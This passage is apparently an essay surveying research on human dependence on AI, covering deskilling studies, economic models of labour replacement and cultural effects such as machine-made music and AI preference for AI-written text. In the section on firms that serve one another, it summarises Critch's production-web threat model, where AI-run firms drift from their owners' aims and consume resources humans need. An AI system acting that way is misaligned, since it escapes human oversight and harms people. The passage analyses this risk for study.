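Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use the word "enfeeblement" for growing dependence on AI for mental tasks that people used to do themselves. This can happen because people lose a skill or never learn it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, uses "deskilling" only for the decay of an existing skill through disuse. In principle, people can undo deskilling simply by resuming the practice that AI displaced, while those who never had the skill also need a teacher.

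The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting such growths in late 2021, after which the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. It compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors did both sets, and each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, with a 95% confidence interval for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

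The drop may not be a loss of skill. The average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced ones hardly changed. The patients also differed between the two periods. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remained. Zhou also notes that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation and longer trends as possible explanations. With the AI switched on, the detection rate was 25.3%, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in endoscopists*. This is also below the rate before AI was introduced, though the difference could be due to chance. If a change in the patients lowered detection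 both with and without AI, skill loss explains less than the full six-point drop.

Two other studies found no decline. In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

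| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly before and after. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A fall as large as the Polish one (0.69) is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The study was also a weak test of dependence among experienced doctors, because the AI hadn't improved their results and they may never have relied on it.

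Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results are compatible if the loss is temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), makes this explanation less convincing. It covers 4,712 patients at one centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, even though AI remained in use in the others. But doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss. Together, the three studies make a large and lasting loss among experienced doctors look unlikely.

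The evidence that AI can stop people from learning is stronger, because it includes randomised experiments. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which some participants had an AI assistant for 12 fraction problems and then lost it without warning. They solved 57% of the next three problems, against 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. The way the researchers excluded weak participants may have exaggerated this gap. They fixed the flaw in a second experiment with 585 people by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank to six points (71% against 77%). People who had mainly asked the AI for answers scored 65%, while those who had asked for hints scored 76%, almost the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison doesn't prove that asking for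 answers caused the difference.

The same pattern appears in programming. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 software developers. Those who had AI while learning did not work significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a later test without it. *Brainrot* (2026) reports that they were weaker at reading and debugging code, the skills the firm in the earlier example would need if it wanted to stop using agents.

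AI doesn't always hinder learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had access to AI did about a quarter of a standard deviation better on a later test without it, and a smaller gain remained after a week. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that the gains went mainly to students who asked for explanations, while those who had AI write text for them lost their gains when they could no longer use it. Convenience may determine which of these habits people form. In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for more help when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed.

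These experiments lasted minutes or days, so they can't show what happens over a career. But if AI mostly prevents learning and rarely erases old skills, a profession could look healthy for decades because its experienced members could still work without AI. The shortage of people with those skills would appear only when they retired.

### Ways out and fallbacks

In Emerson's theory, a dependent party can reduce the supplier's advantage in four ways. It can want the service less, find another source, make the supplier value the relationship more, or leave the supplier with fewer alternatives, for instance by joining with other customers. A city that depends on one AI company could accept slower services, sign up a second company, or bargain jointly with other cities. Suppliers who exploit their position encourage such moves. The Strategist's *Power and interdependence in the Trump era* argues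 that countries unable to leave American networks in the short term will have stronger incentives to leave in the longer run.

A fallback system keeps a service going while people adjust, so it reduces sensitivity more than vulnerability. A hospital's diesel generator can run the operating theatres through a power cut, but it can't replace the grid for a year. The fallback also has to survive whatever disables the main system. Two AI suppliers that rent the same data centre, or build on the same model, may fail together.

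Keeping some experts can also reduce vulnerability, because they can train others. Suppose a country keeps 5% of the experts it would need to do a job without AI, and each can train two more every year. The workforce triples annually, from 5% to 15% to 45%, and exceeds the required number in the third year. A country that keeps only 1% reaches that number in the fifth year. One that keeps nobody has to start from manuals, like the people in Forster's story. The first few experts are therefore worth far more than their own output if the society can survive the years of training.

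Experts also need the right kind of practice. After the Polish centres introduced AI, doctors still did nearly half of the examinations in the study without it. If AI did cause the fall in detection, regular unaided work did not prevent it. Three months of using AI about half the time seems too short to erase decades of experience, so a change in attention is more likely than forgetting. Zhou mentions an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking polyps. This habit might fade soon after doctors stop using AI, but working some days without it may not be enough to correct it.

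People can't take back some work at its present scale, however many experts remain. If agents have written more code than all the available programmers could read, people could manage without the agents only by running less software. Butler made the same point about steam power in his treatise.

Keeping people in practice costs money every year, but it helps only if the machines fail or someone decides to stop using them. A firm that stops training people can therefore undercut one that continues. In an emergency it might be able to hire its rival's experts, but if every firm has stopped training, there will be no experts to hire.

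## Economic dependence: when production no longer needs human labour

Firms also depend on people, both as workers and as customers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this dependence is a large part of what keeps the economy useful to humans. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. The figures are linked because most people can buy things only if someone pays them to work.

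People also steer the economy on purpose, by striking, boycotting companies and refusing to work in industries they dislike. These methods also depend on the economy's need for human labour. A strike does an employer little harm if machines can do the work, and a company that graduates avoid could use AI instead. Kulveit and colleagues expect that if AI replaced workers, households would also lose most of their spending power, unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale.

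They name four pressures towards replacing human workers. The first is competition, which forced the owner of Hammer Co. to buy robots. The second is scale, because a surgeon needs many years of training, while a firm can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power. The third is regulation, because employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, but few such costs apply to AI. The fourth is falling investment in human skills. If students expect AI to translate everything by the time they graduate, they study something else, and the resulting shortage of translators gives publishers another reason to use AI.

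These pressures affect how fast firms replace people once AI can do a job well enough, and governments can change some of them more easily than others. A government could tax labour less and computing power more, but it can't make a surgeon's skills as easy to copy as software.

### Machines as perfect substitutes

Suppose machines can do everything workers can. The simplest model of such an economy is

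Y = L + M

where Y is output, L is human labour and M is machine labour, measured by the number of people who could do the same work. An extra worker always adds one unit of output, so in a competitive market the wage is one unit. Let L and M both start at 100. If L stays fixed and M doubles ten times, machines end up doing the work of 102,400 people. Labour's share of income falls from 50% to about 0.1%, but the wage is still one unit.

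Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of outcome relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose their share of economic influence. In the example, workers can buy exactly what they bought before. But workers' share of firms' sales has fallen from half to a thousandth, so firms have little reason to design anything for them.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) uses a fuller version, Y = A·F(K, L + M), where A is the level of technology and K is other capital, such as buildings and tools. Wages then rise if technology improves or each worker has more of this other capital to work with, and fall if machine workers multiply faster than it does. According to the paper, the Industrial Age raised average pay to about 20 times subsistence because labour was the bottleneck, and there is no reason for labour to keep that role.

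### When land or energy is scarce

The wage in the simplest model holds steady only because production needs nothing except labour. Suppose it also needs land, in a fixed amount R:

Y = (L + M)^α · R^(1−α)

Here 1 − α is the share of income that goes to landowners. If that share is 10%, the same ten doublings cut the wage to about 54% of its starting level and multiply rents by about 275. The amount of land a wage can rent falls by a factor of about 512, whatever the value of α. A worker whose yearly pay once rented ten hectares could then rent about 200 square metres, too little to feed one person by ordinary farming.

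Relative disempowerment can become absolute. In the absolute form that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Goods that need little except computing could still be very cheap, so someone might have unlimited entertainment but be unable to afford a home. Supply chains for human goods could also decay, because firms may stop producing things that only people need if people make up a tiny part of the market.

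Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that an input in fixed supply changes the long-run result even when some tasks always remain for people. In their simulation, where this input receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarcer than capital. But wages don't fall to zero, because investors stop adding machines when another machine would no longer earn enough to justify its cost, and wages settle at the level of that return. The model doesn't show whether a person could live on that wage.

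The outcome also depends on who owns the land. In the example above, a family with a farm gains far more in rent than it loses in wages. People who have only their labour to sell are at greatest risk.

### Work after artificial general intelligence

AI may not replace all human workers even when it is technically able to. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do any kind of work, including physical work, with a finite amount of computing power ("compute"). Some work may need so much compute that employing a person is cheaper. Restrepo then asks what happens if the supply of compute grows without limit.

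The answer depends on the kind of work. Work is a "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing unless there is more of it or its value rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, feeding people and moving goods. Work is "supplementary" if the economy can grow without more of it. Restrepo suggests hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics as examples.

Suppose only people did one kind of bottleneck work. As everything else grew, that work would become more and more valuable, until using compute for it was worth the cost. Restrepo concludes that machines will eventually do at least part of all bottleneck work. If all work is of this kind and all workers are alike, output becomes

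Y = A(Q + cH)

where Q is the supply of compute, H the number of workers, c the compute needed to replace one worker, and A the output from one unit of compute. This has the same form as Y = L + M. People and machines now add to each other's output instead of multiplying it.

The wage is therefore A·c, the value of the compute that a worker saves. If replacing a nurse for an hour takes compute that could produce £50 of goods elsewhere, no hospital will pay a nurse more than £50 an hour, however rich the economy becomes. Supplementary jobs that stay human pay less than their replacement cost, since otherwise firms would automate them too. Pay needn't fall as AI becomes more efficient. If every job takes a tenth of the compute, each unit of compute also produces ten times as much, so A·c stays the same. Workers lose only if the compute needed to do their jobs falls faster than the compute needed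 for other jobs.

Labour's share of income is cH/(Q + cH), which approaches zero as computing capacity, Q, grows. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. If machines needed as much compute as a brain to do a person's work, capacity would have to double 16 to 23 times to match eight billion people. Restrepo cites an estimate that it could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second, which would make the human contribution negligible.

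Restrepo nevertheless argues that workers as a group will not earn less than before AGI. If a representative 1% of them moved to a zone without AI and produced as they used to, they would earn their old wages. If those wages were higher than their pay outside, the move would raise total output, which is impossible if markets already use everyone efficiently. So average pay outside must be at least as high as the old wage. Individual workers could still earn less, and the argument assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If workers in the zone also needed land, they would have to rent it at the price AI companies would pay. Restrepo accepts that the argument then fails, but expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

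Korinek and Suh find that wages can collapse. In their model, tasks complement one another, so machines that do some tasks at first make the human ones more valuable. But the workers they displace move into the remaining tasks. Unless investment in machines keeps pace, labour there becomes so plentiful that pay falls to what a machine would earn. They simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Wages |
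|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year, but never disappear | Rise about as fast as output, which grows 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Disappear within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | Disappear within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Shrink rapidly, then slowly | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

In the baseline AGI scenario, output eventually grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat. If some tasks always remain for people, wages depend on how fast the others are automated. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, long-run wages rise fastest when the set of tasks left to people shrinks by 9% a year, and they keep rising as long as it shrinks by less than 18%. Faster automation makes the economy more productive but displaces workers more quickly than new investment can make them scarce again.

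This collapse is compatible with Restrepo's guarantee, because Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute. Korinek and Suh's numbers imply a starting wage of about 1.4, which falls to 0.5 under full automation, exactly what a worker in their model would produce without machines. Workers earn more than that at the start because they use machines that can't yet replace them. Restrepo's guarantee that pay won't fall below the output of unaided labour therefore allows wages to fall by nearly two thirds.

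Wages do better in both models if AI also automates research. In Restrepo's model, technology then improves as compute grows, and wages rise with technology. For example, if compute grew by 20% a year and technology by 10%, output would grow by 30% and wages by 10%, so labour's share of output would still shrink towards zero. In Korinek and Suh's model, automated research can restart wage growth after a collapse, but they expect fixed inputs to eventually limit that growth.

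### Firms that serve one another

If workers receive a thousandth of all income, most goods need other buyers. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch uses the story of a "production web" to describe where those buyers might come from.

In this story, competing software companies sell an assistant that recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost their whole job, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms, in materials, construction, property and utilities, begin trading mainly with one another. Together with robot factories, they can soon operate without outside suppliers. Their human workers retire on generous terms, and people enjoy plentiful, cheap goods.

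The cheap goods make the web hard to control. In the story, regulators enforcing competition law consider mainly whether consumers are worse off, and consumers aren't. The firms also trade too fast for regulators to follow. By the time people realise that the firms' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the firms too much to stop them. The web gradually uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, which the machines don't need.

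Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves and governments demanding detailed reports. In the last version, countries with looser rules attract the firms and grow rich, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. The outcome is the same each time because competition to produce drives it, no matter who takes each step. Critch concludes that correcting one company or one AI system won't be enough.

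The story shows that production could continue without human customers. A robot maker and a power company can buy from each other as long as both are expanding. It is less clear why firms would stop serving their human owners. If shareholders can still direct the firms' AI, they can take dividends and spend them on food and clean water. The goals of Critch's firms, however, grew out of training for productive business practices and do not quite match what the owners want. Owners might also stop checking decisions because checking slows the firm down.

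Competition need not eliminate every firm that pays its owners. Suppose two firms earn a 20% yearly return, and one reinvests all its profits while the other pays out 5% of them. After 50 years, the first is about one and a half times as large as the second. This advantage is not overwhelming, and a modest tax on reinvested profits could remove it. The danger is greater where firms can seize resources, or where meeting human needs takes up a large share of a scarce resource.

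### Reasons people might keep an income

Comparative advantage is the standard reply to the claim that superior machines will leave people with nothing to do. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. The machine gives up ten reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only one. Both gain if the person cooks and trades each meal to the machine for five reports. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of this argument, since even a far superior AI has other uses for its time.

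The comparative advantage argument assumes that machine time stays scarce and that people can afford to keep working. Even if both hold, people's incomes may not grow. With enough machines, some will cook meals instead of writing reports, and a meal will sell for ten reports however many more machines are added. Restrepo makes the same point about countries, where a large enough trading partner produces both goods and sets their relative price. Comparative advantage also doesn't ensure that pay covers the cost of living. Once lorries were cheap, working horses cost more to feed than they could earn.

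A bottleneck that machines can never remove would protect workers better. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) supposes that at least one essential physical task will always need a human. If physical work always receives a fixed share β of income, labour's share settles at β instead of falling to zero. With β at 0.3, workers would keep 30% of income even if machines did all mental work. The proof is sound, but it assumes the opposite of Restrepo's main premise. A task that is only very expensive to automate doesn't have this effect, because a growing economy will eventually pay to automate it.

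*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies the bottleneck as verification, which means checking that AI has done what people wanted. On this view, unchecked AI work can produce "counterfeit utility", which looks valuable but damages the economy, so human work would move towards setting goals, checking results and accepting liability. This assumes that people remain able to check the work, that machines can't check it well enough in their place, and that someone will pay for the checking. A firm may skip a costly check if its customers or the public will bear the harm, so a society could badly need human verification without creating many jobs in it.

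Some jobs may stay human because people want them to. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there were enough of them, wages would keep growing even after full automation became possible. Restrepo is sceptical, asking whether someone would insist on a human therapist when a tireless AI team matched the best in the world. His doubt is reasonable for services people buy for their results, but less so for a wedding or a football match, where people partly want the human participants themselves. If people spend a constant share of their income on such events, performers' pay will rise with the economy.

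Demand for human service depends on customers being able to recognise a human and still caring about the difference. Korinek and Suh raise doubts about both. Robots may become hard to tell from people, and it may seem wrong to keep a human judge once an AI is demonstrably fairer. Customers also need money. If few people own most of the machines, that demand will depend on what those few choose to buy.

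Governments could also restrict automation to protect wages generally. In a variant of Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, they do so from year 14, and wages grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The restrictions reduce output only slightly at first, but the economy eventually forgoes almost all the output it could have had. Any country that tried this would also have to compete with countries that didn't, which is the problem Critch describes.

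The most promising reply is that people don't need wages if they own the machines or have a claim on their output. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* proposes giving workers a small share of the growing output, and Restrepo suggests a universal income or treating compute as a public resource. In the first example, after ten doublings, a 1% tax on machine income would raise about ten times the total wage bill. People could become much richer than they ever were as workers, and machine owners would barely notice the tax.

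Even a cheap transfer has to be made every year. Ownership and taxation both depend on courts and governments continuing to enforce human claims, which was also the weak point in Moravec's pension plan. A state that no longer needs its citizens' taxes may have less reason to enforce those claims. Income also doesn't guarantee influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to make more of the decisions about investment, hiring and purchases, so people could own a great deal without deciding much.

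### Labour-market and productivity evidence

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), US workers received 53.0% of the output of businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. This measure leaves out government, non-profit institutions and households, so it isn't directly comparable with the 60% of GDP that Kulveit and colleagues cite.

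The labour share has fallen, but most of the causes probably predate modern AI. Hiring Lab puts the share at 65% in the early 1950s, and Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* reports 63.9% for early 2000, before later revisions to the data. Gulf Daily News attributes the long decline to weaker unions and factories moving abroad, and mentions AI only as a possible recent cause.

Productivity is not growing as it does in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios. Output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. It has grown 2.2% a year since late 2019, faster than in the previous business cycle but equal to the average since 1947. Real hourly pay rose 1.0% over the latest year. In its early stages, relative disempowerment would combine rising pay with a falling labour share, but ordinary automation and weak bargaining power can also produce that combination.

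Studies have found no general collapse in employment. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the share of US workers in jobs highly exposed to AI had hardly changed 33 months after ChatGPT appeared. A job's exposure is the proportion of its tasks for which workers could use AI. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* reports that an analysis by Yale's Budget Lab on 14 October 2026 again found no clear effect on employment.

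Young workers may be an exception. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms were mainly hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more, and the decline was concentrated where AI mostly takes over tasks instead of helping workers do them.

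The gap persisted when the researchers excluded technology firms and allowed for higher interest rates and remote work. But it shrank when they controlled for education and was larger in their sample than in national surveys, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. They treat it as an early indicator, not proof that AI was the cause. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* adds that occupations also differ in pandemic over-hiring, exposure to tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers, which could produce similar patterns.

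Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the effect in unemployment instead. They found no significant rise among recent US graduates in summer 2026, either compared with earlier summers or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. This is consistent with the payroll finding, because someone who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in sales is missing from programming without being unemployed.

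Reports from other countries also suggest that job losses are concentrated among young workers and in particular industries. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First*, the Bank of Korea found that employment of people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, with 94% of the loss in highly exposed industries. Employment of people in their fifties rose in the same industries. The article also cites Goldman Sachs estimates that call-centre employment was 39% below its earlier trend in the United States and 27% below it in Germany. Goldman Sachs cautions that such correlations don't show AI was solely responsible.

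The evidence on pay is less settled. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, estimate that real wage growth in highly exposed occupations fell by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment adjusted but base pay did not. Their individual payroll records can separate young workers from experienced ones better than Edlich and Slok's comparison of 321 occupations. Edlich and Slok's estimate would also include the effect of anything else that slowed pay in those occupations after 2023. Both work for Apollo, an investment firm.

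These data are evidence against claims that AI had caused mass unemployment or explosive growth by late 2026. The fall in junior hiring gives some support to Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that firms will invest less in human skills before automation is complete.

Economists can't yet test the long-run predictions against data. Restrepo's results apply once compute can do all essential work, and in Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario wages rise before they collapse. Both the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios would therefore produce a healthy labour market at this stage. To tell them apart, economists would need to measure how quickly machines are taking over tasks that only people can do now, and whether investment is growing fast enough to keep labour scarce in the tasks that remain.

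## Cultural dependence: when machines make and select culture

People who no longer earned wages could still influence society through what they wrote, taught and believed, provided people still did most of the cultural work. A society depends culturally on machines to the extent that it relies on them for this work and couldn't bear the losses from doing it without them. This work consists of producing works and ideas, choosing which of them people see, and serving as the companion or adviser with whom people form their views.

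A society can hand one part of its culture to machines and keep the others. A radio presenter who picks machine-made songs has handed over only production, while a video site that automatically ranks clips filmed by its users has handed over only selection. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave their husband relies on a machine for advice, even if people wrote every book in the house.

### How culture evolves

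*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines culture as information that people acquire from others and that can affect their behaviour. Culture evolves through variation, transmission and selection, conditions much like Lewontin's but with transmission between people in place of inheritance. Chinese gunpowder added variation to European culture, the printing press changed how knowledge was transmitted, and the Renaissance changed selection by changing which examples people wanted to follow. The paper argues that intelligent machines are now changing all three processes.

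Their best example of machine-made variation comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and in the second game it made a move that it estimated a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games, by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. The quality of professional players' decisions had hardly improved since 1950 but rose sharply after AlphaGo appeared. Players copied the program, but they also developed moves unlike both its own and those of earlier players.

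In Go, people can easily recognise a good idea because good moves win games. According to *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), machine discoveries last in human groups only if they meet certain conditions, including being easy to pass on and having a recognisable advantage. A political slogan or a theory of parenting has no score, so people may adopt it because it is appealing or common.

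Recommendation systems, which rank posts, songs and products, affect what spreads but add nothing new. Chatbots pass on knowledge in conversation, as a teacher does. People also select among machines, by choosing which to use and by rating answers that companies then use in training. This selection currently gives people considerable influence, but it favours machines that people like, which may not be the ones that are good for them.

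### What human hosts prevented

Kulveit and colleagues use cultural evolution to explain why culture has stayed reasonably compatible with human welfare. Until now, every idea has needed people to adopt it and pass it on. Some ideas, such as recipes and currency, spread because they help the people who adopt them. Others spread by exploiting psychological weaknesses, but communities that adopted very harmful ideas tended to lose out to other communities, and the ideas declined with them.

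Suppose a belief leads its followers to refuse medical care. Each year they win converts equal to 20% of their number, but 30% die or leave. The group therefore shrinks by 10% a year, from 10,000 followers to about 1,200 after 20 years. If chatbots also bring in 1,000 converts a year, regardless of the group's size, it stays at 10,000 indefinitely. The belief still depends on someone paying to run the chatbots, but that could be a company that profits from the conversations and bears none of the harm.

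Kulveit and colleagues accept that the human limit on culture was always loose, since ideologies have driven people to commit genocide. But they argue that even those ideologies needed enough living supporters to survive. Machines that could write, spread and choose ideas by themselves would remove this requirement.

They expect people to adopt AI in culture partly because it can supply patience and affection that many people can't easily get from others, and because it produces personalised stories and songs cheaply. As more of cultural life passes through AI, avoiding it becomes harder, much as it is hard to deal with a court without a lawyer. People also need time to learn to resist new kinds of manipulation, and AI could develop persuasive ideas faster than people learn to resist them.

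Once machines pass on culture, ideas that machines easily understand and reproduce gain an advantage. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes became volatile and defensive and called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported them, and the texts entered the training data of later models. Llama 3.1 405B, another company's model, falls into similar behaviour after only a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and companies now usually adjust their models to prevent such behaviour, so in this case people could still remove a pattern they disliked.

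Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment in culture, as they do in the economy. In the relative form, human culture flourishes but becomes marginal. They compare this with the Indigenous cultures of North America, whose artists have better tools and wider distribution than before, but which have little influence in the surrounding states. Most books and films might still be for people, but AI would make and select them, so people would have less power to change culture's direction.

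In the absolute form, people no longer benefit from culture. It might change too fast for them to understand, or AI systems might use them as a resource in cultural conflicts they can barely follow. Beliefs hostile to humans could then persist without human support. (A later section discusses the spread of ideas that welcome humanity's replacement.)

### Machine-made songs and papers

Music streaming provides the clearest figures on machine production. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reports that the company received almost 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in April. Its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the number had risen to nearly 90,000 by July, more than half of all deliveries on peak days.

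These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams, and Deezer found that 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If that proportion still holds, genuine listening to AI music is between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams. But Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and credits its own measures for their low share of streams. To find out whether listeners dislike AI music or just never come across it, Deezer could recommend unlabelled AI tracks to a random group of listeners and see how often they skipped them.

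The sheer number of uploads also makes it harder to choose music without machines. If an AI track lasts three minutes on average, 90,000 of them take 4,500 hours to play, so more than 560 people would have to listen for eight hours a day to hear each one once. Deezer uses an automatic detection tool instead. Musicians can still make all the music people want to hear, but listeners increasingly need software to find it.

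AI is also common in scientific writing. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a vocabulary analysis implying that researchers used a language model on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research. It also cites an estimate that a model may have substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in peer reviews at AI conferences. Many of these uses are probably harmless corrections by people who had already formed their own opinions. But according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), model edits often change what a text means and make it more emotional and argumentative than human edits do. It also finds that machine-written text is already affecting the criteria reviewers use to judge AI papers. Reviewers help decide which papers are published, so a model that changes their criteria also influences that decision.

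### When models choose

If models preferred text by other models, they would put human writers at a disadvantage whenever they did the choosing. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested this with 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each had one description by a person and others by language models. Five models then chose between the human version and a machine version of the same item, seeing each pair in both orders. Human judges made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written what. When GPT-4 had written the machine version, it won this often:

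| Item | Chosen by models | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The comparison with people matters because the models might simply have written better descriptions. That could explain much of the preference for papers and films, since people also usually chose GPT-4's text. It can't easily explain the result for products, where people preferred the human version. But only 13 people took part, with six judging each kind of item, and with text by the older GPT-3.5 the gap was smaller, disappearing for films.

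Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objects that the models may be responding to style rather than recognising that another AI wrote the text. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, point out that experts typically wrote the human product descriptions and abstracts, so the models were not just rejecting amateur work. Yu's distinction affects whether the result counts as discrimination, but human authors can lose sales whichever explanation is right.

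*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data to see whether each model favoured its own writing in particular. The estimated extra preference was about 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1 to 5, so there may be none. Some models also tended to favour the first or second text in a pair because of its position. Because every pair appeared in both orders, this tendency pulled the results towards 50% and probably hid part of the preference for machine text.

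A shared taste could change culture faster than rival tastes would, because these models all push writers in the same direction. If each model favoured only its own prose, their preferences would partly cancel out. Suppose GPT-4 writes half of all product descriptions, a buyer chooses between random pairs, and sellers imitate the winners. If models choose at the rates in the table, the machine style's share rises from 50% to 70% after one round and 86% after two. If people choose, it falls to 43% and then 36%. This example only illustrates how much depends on who chooses, since newer models may have different tastes and real sellers also care about price and reputation.

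### Words people learn from chatbots

Chatbots can also influence what people say when no machine is present. Early versions of ChatGPT greatly overused words such as "delve" and "meticulous". When these words appear in an article, the writer may just have pasted in ChatGPT's text, so two groups of researchers looked at unscripted speech.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 737,083 hours of podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, a study they have since extended to April 2026. They estimated each word's expected use from a mix of other words whose use had followed the same course before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was about 44% more common than expected in science and technology podcasts (confidence interval 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became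 more common.

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), a smaller study of 22.1 million words from science and technology podcasts, found a moderate overall rise in 20 AI-associated words and no significant change in their synonyms. Fourteen of the words rose and six fell, two of them ("crucial" and "realm") significantly. Anderson and colleagues compared only the years before and after 2022, so they left the cause open. Yakura and colleagues have better evidence that ChatGPT was responsible, because the words it favoured showed no comparable rise at earlier dates.

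They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, for instance "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, the participants described new pictures without the chatbot. They used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 of them had noticed any pattern in its vocabulary. People pick up words from one another to a similar degree, but a few systems now talk with hundreds of millions of people.

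Use of "delve" later fell below its expected level, by 15% in science and technology podcasts. The decline began around mid-2024, as people learned that the word was a sign of AI writing and newer models used it less. Other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", remained more common. Speakers can evidently reject a machine habit once they recognise it, but in the experiment almost nobody did. It is unknown whether opinions spread in the same way. People often defend their opinions but have no reason to resist saying "mug".

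### Chatbots as advisers

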